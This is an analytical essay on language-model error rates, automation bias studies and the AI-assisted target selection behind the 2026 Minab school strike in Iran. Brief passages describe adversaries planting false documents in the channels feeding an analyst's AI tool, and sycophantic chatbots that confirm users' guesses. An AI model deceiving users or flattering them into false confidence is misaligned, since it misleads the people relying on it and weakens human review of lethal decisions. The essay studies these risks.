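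Misreading, one of the remaining errors, is fairly rare when a model summarises a single news article. Bang and colleagues report that many leading models had error rates below 5% on this task by December 2024, and GPT-4o's was 1.5%. Long documents that lack the answer are a harder test. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani (2026) asked models 204 questions about figures that the target document did not contain. GPT-5.5 avoided making up a figure 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 only 81.4%.

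GPT-5.5 did very well on this test, although it readily guessed from memory in the other. A buyer who chose a model for an intelligence archive by its memory score could easily pick the wrong one. Kalai and colleagues note that retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

Language models also make mistakes when combining sources. Bang and colleagues describe FaithEval, a set of about 4,900 problems in which the supplied documents lack the answer, contradict each other or contradict common knowledge. Models had substantial difficulty with contradictory documents, especially when the conflict was subtle. Intelligence archives contain many subtle conflicts, such as two reports about ships with similar names. A model can quote both reports correctly but wrongly conclude that they describe the same ship.

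A language model that reads its sources accurately will still repeat information that is out of date. The planners of NATO's strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade relied on maps and databases that did not show the embassy at its current address. A language model connected to the same databases would have repeated the error and cited them as its source. Showing the date of each source helps only if someone knows that a building may have changed hands since then.

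Planted documents are worse, because someone has designed them to be believed. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, forged papers about uranium from Niger reached American intelligence. One letter bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years before its date. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency exposed the forgery by checking such details against public records. A language model with a search engine might well have caught that error if asked to look for one, but if asked only to summarise the file, it would probably have included the forged claims without flagging them.

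FaithEval shows that better faithfulness to sources won't solve this, because somebody still has to judge whether a source is reliable. When a document contradicts common knowledge, the test marks a model as correct if it follows the document. This is a reasonable test of faithfulness, but a model with a perfect score would also repeat the claims in any forged document. The models in the study often fell back on common knowledge instead. This might protect against a crude fake, but it could also make a model dismiss a true report that seems surprising, such as one that an enemy has moved its headquarters into a former school.

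### From civilian questions to war

Scores on civilian tests are a reasonable guide to how a model will do at military work that resembles civilian work. A model that summarises commercial maintenance manuals well will probably do well with an army's. These scores are a much weaker guide to how it will do at intelligence and targeting.

Language models invent facts partly because some facts are rare in their training data. The grid reference of a new ammunition store may appear in only one report. Classified reports are normally absent from a commercial model's training data, so their jargon and code names may also be unfamiliar. Kalai and colleagues list this kind of mismatch between training text and later questions as a separate cause of error. Benchmark questions, by contrast, need published answers, and HalluLens assumes that its Wikipedia pages were in the models' training data. Outsiders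 cannot build a test from secret files, and an agency that builds one has good reasons not to publish it.

A benchmark error rate can understate how often a model will be wrong when an enemy is trying to deceive it. The benchmark gives an average over a fixed set of questions that nobody wrote to create a particular false belief. An enemy would try to create such beliefs, and if it learned which channels feed an analyst's tool, it could plant false material there about the few questions that matter most. A model that was wrong on 1% of a random sample could then be wrong on most of those questions.

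Benchmarks also need known correct answers. Researchers can check a model's claims against Wikipedia immediately, but a military force may learn what a warehouse contained only after an attack, or never. A damage report can show that a missile hit the intended building without showing that the building was a military target. The force therefore cannot easily work out its own error rate. It also cannot tell whether a model that seems 90% sure is right nine times out of ten, so any confidence threshold it sets is largely guesswork.

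Performance varies a good deal even among civilian subjects. In the first AA-Omniscience results, the leading models in the six fields came from three laboratories, and the company behind the benchmark advised choosing a model by the task rather than by its overall score. An armed force would likewise have to choose models by how well they perform on its own tasks and data.

### Falling error rates and fallible analysts

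Supporters of military use can fairly say that the models are improving fast. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, the best net score rose from 4.8 to 44 in less than a year. GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of those questions, and a few months later Claude Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 24%. Objections that rest on the HalluLens figures from 2024 are out of date.

Part of the improvement comes from models declining to answer more often. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1 but makes far fewer mistakes. This is usually a good trade for intelligence work, because an analyst who gets no answer can still look elsewhere but may not do so after getting a false one. The trade is less attractive for a staff that bought the tool to save time.

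Supporters of military AI can also point to human error in intelligence, as they do in targeting. American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, relying partly on an informant who had made up his story. To show that a model is worse than the people it would assist, researchers would have to measure both on the same work.

Comparing error rates alone leaves out two differences. The first is volume. Suppose an office writes 10 reports a day, 5% of which contain a serious falsehood, and then adopts a tool that lets it write 100 a day with an error rate of 2%. Each report is now more reliable, but the office sends out two false reports a day instead of one every two days. The second difference is that analysts who all use the same model may all make the same mistake. Two people who reach the same conclusion separately provide some confirmation,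 but they may provide none if they both asked the same chatbot.

A fair trial would use old intelligence questions whose answers the government has since learned but never made public, so that no model could have learned them in training. Some teams of analysts would use a language model and others would not, all with the same archive and deadline, and the model would also answer alone. The archive would include outdated reports and forgeries, and it would not contain the answers to some questions. Before the trial, commanders would decide how heavily to penalize a false claim, a missed fact and an "I don't know" for each kind of task.

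The trial would have to count false claims per report and per day, and record how many teams made the same mistake. If teams using a model did better on all three measures, the argument from human error would be strong for those tasks. If they made fewer false claims per report but more per day, the case for the tool would depend on whether anyone had time to check the extra reports.

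## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors

Armed forces rely on human reviewers to catch a model's mistakes before anyone acts on them. Psychologists studied how well people do this long before chatbots existed, mainly in aviation, medicine and the monitoring of automated equipment. They call it an error of commission when a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a wrongly labelled house. An error of omission occurs when a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, for example by approving a strike because the summary left out the clinic next door.

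### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested automation bias on a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. They sampled about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

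Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In each round they gave an answer, saw a recommendation, and could then keep or change their answer.

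The recommendation came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The instructions described this adviser as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still going through it. The advice was right or wrong at random. These three factors made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants got no recommendation and could not change their answer.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. They did so most often when a well-tested human analyst advised them, but if the adviser was still in training, they preferred the algorithm. The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, based on quiz questions, how much the person had heard about AI, and experience with programming and AI products. After advice from the algorithm, people with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with a peak of 25% for those with middling scores and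 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

The curve shows reliance rather than overtrust, because switching from a wrong answer to a right one counted the same as the reverse. Participants also got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right on average, barely better than chance, and people who cannot do a task are often wise to take advice. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the upper end of the curve rests on few experts. Among participants who had done badly in practice, those who knew more about AI used the algorithm's advice better, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

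### From civilians to cadets

Horowitz and Kahn argued that civilians were suitable participants because fairly junior personnel would do this kind of identification, and they saw no reason why such personnel would behave differently from civilians. In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) found a reason to expect a difference. They repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

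The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, against 52% for the civilians. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of rounds and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex.

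Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was not (4.6%), while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. A survey of civilians can therefore show that a bias exists and suggest what to test next, but it is a poor guide to how often trained officers will show that bias or what will influence them.

Cadets are not experienced officers. Fewer than half of those invited took part, and none had a commander waiting for an answer. The civilians they were compared with had taken the test in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was released. The adviser in the aircraft experiment also gave only a verdict, without the paragraph of reasons that a language model would supply. The researchers acknowledge that, because West Point selects its students, the experiment cannot show that West Point's training made the difference.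 They describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so there is little such evidence. Wargames that compare expert players with models test what each would choose, not whether the experts notice a model's mistakes.

### When the adviser is a chatbot

Experiments with chatbots have found much more deference, though the participants were civilians doing civilian tasks. In March 2026 Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* introduced several of these studies to military readers. In one, the January 2026 Wharton business school preprint *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents,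 but it costs 5.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. Participants with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Those with access were also more confident than people working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

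Defense One wrote that these users relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. The experiment does not show that, because nobody told the participants which answers were wrong. Most of those who followed a bad answer may not have noticed the error.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a Princeton study that Defense One also cited, used a task closer to intelligence work. Participants talked to a chatbot while trying to discover the hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. An ordinary chatbot had the same effect as one instructed to offer examples that fitted the participant's guess. With either, people became more confident but were less likely to find the rule than people shown random sequences that obeyed it. The random sequences exposed people to numbers they had not expected. An analyst who asks for evidence that a compound is a headquarters could be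 misled in the same way, even if every document the model finds is genuine.

Like the language models described in the previous section, people who use them may start to guess when they should say "I don't know". Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always allowed them to decline to answer. They chose details that rarely appear in online text and a model that almost always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a later experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

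Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one helped a little. They asked the AI less often and got more answers right. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared on the screen whether people wanted it or not, much like military software that puts a score or a summary at the top of every file. Even with money at stake, people shown this advice declined to answer only 7% of the questions, compared with 39% for people without AI.

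These figures can't be used to predict how intelligence staff would perform, because the researchers made the advice wrong far more often than a good model would be and used questions that tempt people into error or that participants could not look up. Analysts also have professional training and, ideally, the source documents. But the experiments do show that people can feel more certain while doing worse, so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that the review was careful.

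### Good prose and short deadlines

A language model usually gives reasons along with its answer, but how well they guard against error depends on how easily the reader can check them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for flaws in software, summarizes research on people showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation that cites one paragraph of one intercept is easy to check, but a well-written page on why forty phone records suggest a courier network is not.

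Users also tend not to know that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes. CSET warns commanders that language models can make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) argue that a system that talks in ordinary language encourages operators to treat it like a human companion and to give it tasks that nobody has tested it on. A tool that only marks vehicles in photographs does not carry this risk.

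Time pressure makes people check less. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, a 30-second timer made people 12 percentage points less likely to correct the chatbot when it was wrong, according to Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026). The effect was smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in computational pathology. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's advice and 1 means adopting it fully, 28 participants averaged 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it.

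Shaw and Nave report that when the chatbot was right, it made up for some of the accuracy people lost under time pressure. An officer with half a minute may therefore do better with a good model than without one, but is also least able to notice when the model is wrong. A former senior official told Defense One that demand for speed tends to grow during a war, because after about two weeks a force has worked through its prepared list of targets and wants new ones.

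### Patriot and Lavender

Two field cases show what hurried or passive review can look like in war. Neither is known to involve generative AI.

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automatic tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a combination of human and machine failures that began with an error in the automated aid, in an organisation that normally left the system on its automatic settings. Their account is only a few sentences long and relies on earlier investigations, so it cannot show how much the crews' own trust contributed. A crew that follows its unit's standard settings is obeying a policy, which a course on automation bias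 would not change.

The other case is Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people as suspected militants. +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in April 2024 that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, even though the army knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. Their sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

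Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, that the claim about 20-second reviews was probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since commanders who have accepted a known error rate have little reason to give reviewers much time. Records of how long each review took and how often reviewers refused a target would settle the matter, but none are public. Even if the 20-second figure is accurate, it does not prove overtrust, because a reviewer might doubt the machine but have no time to act on that doubt.

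### Fifty false nominations in a thousand

The number of wrong targets attacked depends on the reviewers as well as the system's accuracy. Suppose, hypothetically, that a system nominates 1,000 targets and 50 of them are false. Reviewers who catch 80% of the false targets stop 40, so 10 are attacked. Reviewers who mostly defer to the same system and catch only 30% stop 15, so 35 are attacked, three and a half times as many.

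This assumes that reviewers can find evidence the model did not have, or at least did not misread. Suppose instead that 30 of the 50 errors come from an out-of-date database that the reviewers also use, like the one that misplaced the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Both groups see the same wrong entry and approve all 30. They can catch errors only among the other 20. With F false nominations, a share s of them hidden in shared data, and a catch rate c for the rest, the number that gets through is

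F × [s + (1 − s) × (1 − c)]

| Reviewers | Own evidence for every target | 30 errors in shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Catch 80% of the errors they can see | 10 get through | 34 get through |
| Catch 30% of the errors they can see | 35 get through | 44 get through |

With shared data, the careful reviewers do about as badly as the deferential ones did with independent evidence, and adding more reviewers barely helps. If a second careful reviewer caught 80% of what the first one missed, the 10 missed errors would fall to 2 with independent evidence, but the 34 missed with shared data would fall only to about 31. A fresh photograph of the building, or a call to someone who knows the street, could help more than any number of extra reviewers. The aircraft experiments don't measure this danger because they count only changes of answer, and a participant whose wrong first answer matched the advice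 had no reason to change it.

A better model can also lead to a worse result. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. In the same example, suppose a new model makes 20 false nominations in 1,000 instead of 50, but reviewers who used to catch 80% of them relax and catch 30%. Then 14 get through instead of 10. At that catch rate, the new model would have to make 14 errors or fewer to let through fewer than the old one. Nobody has published catch rates from real targeting, so nobody outside the military can say which of these numbers is most realistic.

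### Ignoring a system that is right

Undertrust is the opposite mistake, when people ignore a system they should trust. It can also be deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgement instead.

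They also report that undertrust was far more common than overtrust in the aircraft experiment, with cadets rejecting correct advice from the algorithm in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. Those figures are probably much too high. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds in which they would have received any advice from the algorithm (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). The 516 rounds therefore seem to include those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

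The number of refusals can be roughly corrected for rounds in which cadets already agreed with the advice. About half of the 516 rounds, or 258, would have had correct advice, and cadets kept their first answer in 229 of them. If they were right at first as often as in practice, they already agreed with the advice in about 199. That leaves about 30 real refusals rather than 229, compared with 29 rounds in which a cadet accepted the correction. By this estimate, cadets turned down about half of all valid corrections, which is still a serious problem.

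Overtrust is dangerous when a tool nominates targets, but undertrust is the greater risk when a tool warns of civilians nearby, because a reviewer who dismisses a true warning removes a protection. General advice to be sceptical of AI would help reviewers catch false nominations, but it would also lead them to dismiss true warnings. Scepticism could also make a targeting tool less useful. If reviewers in the invented example rejected one in ten of the 950 valid nominations, they would discard 95 of them to stop at most 50 false ones. A commander might accept that loss to protect civilians, but would be less likely to keep paying for the software.

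### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Training is the most popular remedy. By October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias. CSET recommends examinations for operators involved in lethal operations and regular certification of their units. The West Point results are encouraging but do not isolate the effect of training, and the cadets were apparently no better than civilians at accepting correct advice. If people with a middling knowledge of AI rely on it most, as Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests, a short introductory course could lead complete beginners to rely on it more. Their survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course, so this possibility needs testing. Practice on cases where the system fails seems more promising than a lecture on how neural networks work.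 Defense One found little sign that the Pentagon was maintaining its users' judgement or monitoring how the tools affected them.

There is weaker evidence for showing users how uncertain an AI is. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) suggests signals that flag when an AI is unsure, but offers this as a design idea, not a tested result. The cadets were more willing to change their answers when their adviser was described as well tested, even though the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions. A figure such as "90% confident" could also sway users without making the advice any better, since armed forces would struggle to check it against their own results.

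There is better evidence for making people judge before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. It does not eliminate the problem, because participants in both aircraft experiments also answered first, and the civilians still had an estimated 18% chance of following wrong advice. A reviewer can write down what a photograph shows before opening the system's label, which takes perhaps a minute, but forming an independent view of a 300-page file requires reading it, which is the work the model was supposed to save. People also need to base their first judgement on separate evidence, or they will repeat any error in a database they share with the machine.

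In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, small payments and immediate feedback on each answer also made people 19 percentage points more likely to overrule the chatbot when it was wrong, according to Ars Technica. They still did worse with a faulty chatbot than with none. Such feedback is scarce in war, where the truth about a target may take months to emerge. Airport security has a partial solution in software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. A targeting staff could similarly mix known false nominations into its queue, with a reliable block to keep them from reaching a weapon. It could then measure what share it catches and whether that share drops late in a shift or after an update to the model.

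The simplest remedy may be to make it easy to disagree with the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. If approving a target takes one click and refusing it takes a written justification, the software pushes tired reviewers towards approval. Requiring the same short note for either decision would remove that push but would slow the queue.

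## Target selection in the 2026 Iran campaign and the Minab school strike

No armed force has published how often its reviewers catch a false target. The nearest substitute is what journalists and officials have revealed about the American and Israeli bombing of Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American planners used generative AI on a large scale in their part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, which The Decoder described as the first such use in combat. Within hours of the first strikes, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The public evidence ties that strike to old data and a rushed review, but not to a language model.

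### What Claude did and what other software did

US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Anthropic's language model Claude inside the Maven Smart System. Anthropic was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon at the time. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists six basic functions of the system, taken from the documentation of its maker, Palantir. Generative AI is one of the six, and others include image recognition and target management.

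Early press accounts described a large role for Claude. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quoted a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), The Washington Post's sources said that Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied exact coordinates. Two of the sources said that pairing Maven with Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into something planners could do during the fighting. This does not establish which of these tasks Claude performed.

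Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) gives Claude a smaller role. It describes Maven as a set of components whose main jobs are generating targets, matching weapons to them and assessing the damage. Maven finds possible targets by comparing military databases with open sources, which may include social media. Specialised models detect objects in satellite images, and the software for merging data and assessing damage is older than any language model. Drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, the article concludes that Claude coordinates the other components and gives the operator a simpler way to use them, but does not itself recommend targets.

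This is plausible, but it is an outsider's reconstruction. An interface can also shape a target list without recommending anything. Suppose a planner asks in plain English for naval sites near the Strait of Hormuz. If the language model turns that request into a database search, its search terms determine which sites appear. If it then condenses each file to two lines, the planner may not learn that the latest photograph of a site is eight years old. Investigators could use logs of such exchanges to judge how much Claude affected target selection, but none are public.

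Claude may not have been the only language model in use. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that the Pentagon, in a sworn statement, credited xAI's Grok model with helping US forces fire at 2,000 targets in 96 hours. The Pentagon made the statement to help block a lawsuit over pollution from xAI's data centres, so it had a reason to stress how much it needed Grok. "Helping" could also mean anything from ranking targets to formatting a spreadsheet.

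People made the formal decisions. In Joshi's outline, which broadly follows the usual targeting cycle, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a no-strike list of places such as schools. A weapons specialist, a lawyer and the war planners then work through the database. A former senior defence official told the Post that a three-star commander usually gives the final approval. But if the database records a school as part of a naval base, nobody has a reason to put it on the no-strike list, and the lawyer and the commander start from the wrong description.

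### The campaign in numbers

The best-supported figure is that US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It comes from a Washington Post report that The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprinted in part, and officials later gave Bloomberg a similar number. Kane and Chaudhry cite the Post for a stronger claim, that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in that time. But according to The Decoder's summary, the Post said the system suggested hundreds of targets. That is compatible with the strike count, because the system may have proposed only some of the targets that were struck.

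The campaign total comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who said that US forces had used Maven against "13,000 targets in 38 days", according to Breaking Defense. Kane and Chaudhry write of 13,000 strikes, which is a different quantity because one target can be struck several times. An Israeli official told the Post in March that Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets.

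Over 38 days, 13,000 targets come to about 342 a day. The pace was faster in the first 12 days. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, the twelfth day, which leaves 7,500 for the other 26 days, or about 290 a day.

The third published figure, 5,000 targets in a single day, is the system's supposed capacity. Kane and Chaudhry attribute it to the book *Project Maven*. It is almost 15 times the campaign's daily average, and it does not measure how many targets people can check in a day.

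### How many reviewers the pace requires

At 1,000 targets a day, a new one comes up every 86 seconds. Each target could still get more than 86 seconds of attention, because many people can work at once. If a force attacks T targets a day and spends m minutes reviewing each, the number of people who must be at work at any moment is

T × m / 1,440

where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. Suppose that a review takes 30 minutes, enough to open the file, look at a recent image and check how old the sources are. This is an illustration, since the Pentagon has not published its real review times.

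| Targets a day | One target every | Staff-hours of review | People at work around the clock | Staff needed on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 342 (campaign average) | 4 min 13 s | 171 | 7 | 14 |
| 1,000 (first day) | 86 s | 500 | 21 | 42 |
| 5,000 (claimed capacity) | 17 s | 2,500 | 104 | 208 |

The US military could easily find 42 reviewers, and probably 208. Those numbers are harder to reconcile with the staff savings claimed for Maven. Tech Brew wrote that about 20 people in the Iran campaign apparently did work that had once taken 2,000. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the same numbers for an American army corps in 2022, so somebody may have applied the earlier figures to Iran. If the claim is true of Iran and those 20 people worked 12-hour shifts, they had 240 staff-hours a day. On the first day, that allowed about 14 minutes per target for all their work, including checking.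 At 5,000 targets a day, they would have less than three minutes per target.

Even with more staff, a commander who personally approved 1,000 targets at one minute each would need 16 hours and 40 minutes. Commanders can delegate approvals or give them in batches, but then the person whose judgement is supposed to be the safeguard sees less of each file.

Much of the review probably took place before the day of the strike, not on the day itself as assumed above. The former senior official told the Post that the United States had spent decades developing plans and targets for a possible war with Iran. The Israeli military said the two countries had put "thousands of hours" into identifying sites. Even 2,000 hours would have allowed two hours for each of the first day's American targets.

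But an early review goes out of date, so an old target needs another check shortly before an attack. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have been rechecked, given the speed and scale of the operation. Planners also added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war. The first day's list may therefore have included both sites that analysts had studied years earlier and sites that they had barely looked at.

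### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that used to belong to the neighboring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The base was still in use. Just Security dates the school's separation from the base to between 2013 and 2016, when it gained fences, playgrounds and bright new paint. According to the Post's analysis of satellite images, the wall went up in 2015 and the separate entrances were added between 2015 and early 2016.

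After the bombing of Iran began, school staff called parents to fetch their children. Some parents were arriving when two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school building and its grounds.

Iranian state media soon reported at least 175 dead, but in April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks that toll down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Bloomberg reports that at least 123 children died. Of the 120 pupils on the prosecutor's list, 73 were boys, although many reports call the school a girls' school.

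President Trump suggested that Iran might have fired the missile. Iran has no Tomahawks, and eight munitions experts told the Post that video of the attack appeared to show one. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that an American military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

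### How the old label survived

The DIA keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, and each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. Neither the DIA nor Central Command's own intelligence staff corrected the school's entry, though a person familiar with the process told the Post that one of the two was probably responsible for it.

At least one US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Bloomberg interviewed the officials for *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which appeared in the Los Angeles Times. The analyst recorded the changes in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Evidence against the old label therefore existed almost seven years before the strike, but a targeting officer would not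 have seen it.

Before the war, staff loaded the school's site into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, along with other potential targets. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Guard's navy was a high priority. The school eventually became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had taken hours to prepare target lists in earlier conflicts, but with Maven they did much of the work in several minutes.

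Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to the officials, who called this over-reliance on AI. It is not clear why the staff expected this. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms.

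If the officials are right, the staff took the absence of a warning to mean that someone or something had checked. This was an unusual kind of overtrust, unlike that in the automation bias experiments, where participants accepted a bad recommendation over their own judgement. Psychologists would call the result an error of omission. A more accurate system might not prevent such an error, because the staff were relying on a check that the system may never have been built to make.

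Three of CNN's sources gave a somewhat different account, saying that senior commanders had bypassed repeated warnings that intelligence about targets in Iran was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. In the version that the television station KEYT carried, two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

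Bloomberg's sources describe people who waited for a warning that did not come, while CNN's describe people who received warnings and went ahead. Both accounts can be true if the alerts appeared in a different system, or if they reached commanders but not the staff who used Maven. Better software could help if nobody received a warning, but if commanders ignored one, the armed forces need a rule about who may override an alert and a record of why they did so.

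Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams, whose job included asking who might be inside a building, by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. At half an hour per target, one person would need more than 60 eight-hour days to review the first day's 1,000 targets. Ten people would need a little over six days and could have finished before the war. No team member reviewed the school, partly because the Pentagon had decided not to involve the teams in planning. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and nobody knows whether one would have raised doubts about this site.

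Haste does not fully explain the error, because the database entry was wrong for about a decade and nobody was in a hurry for most of that time. But the order for an overwhelming first day, which the officials say compressed the time for finalising targets, took away one of the last chances to notice the error. Finding it would not have needed a long investigation, since commercial satellite images from 2018 show painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. If comparing a target's label with a recent image takes ten minutes, seven people working around the clock could check 1,000 targets in a day. They would have needed to look at the images, because rereading the DIA's entry would not have revealed the error.

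### What the official inquiries have concluded

The Pentagon has not published a finding. Its full investigation began in March, and officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several months. They said that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI had contributed to the attack. Their account is stronger evidence than outside speculation because they took part in the inquiry, but readers cannot check how the investigators weighed these causes or what they meant by AI.

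In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report back until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was ongoing. The press has reported no change since the elections. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian digest drawing on The Atlantic's reporting, noted that the causes of the school strike were still undisclosed.

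A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would not begin as long as the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing.

In September 2026, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission examined the Minab strike and another on the town of Lamerd that killed 22 people. It said that the failure to verify the school as a military target "went beyond negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the finding is not legally binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished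 nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

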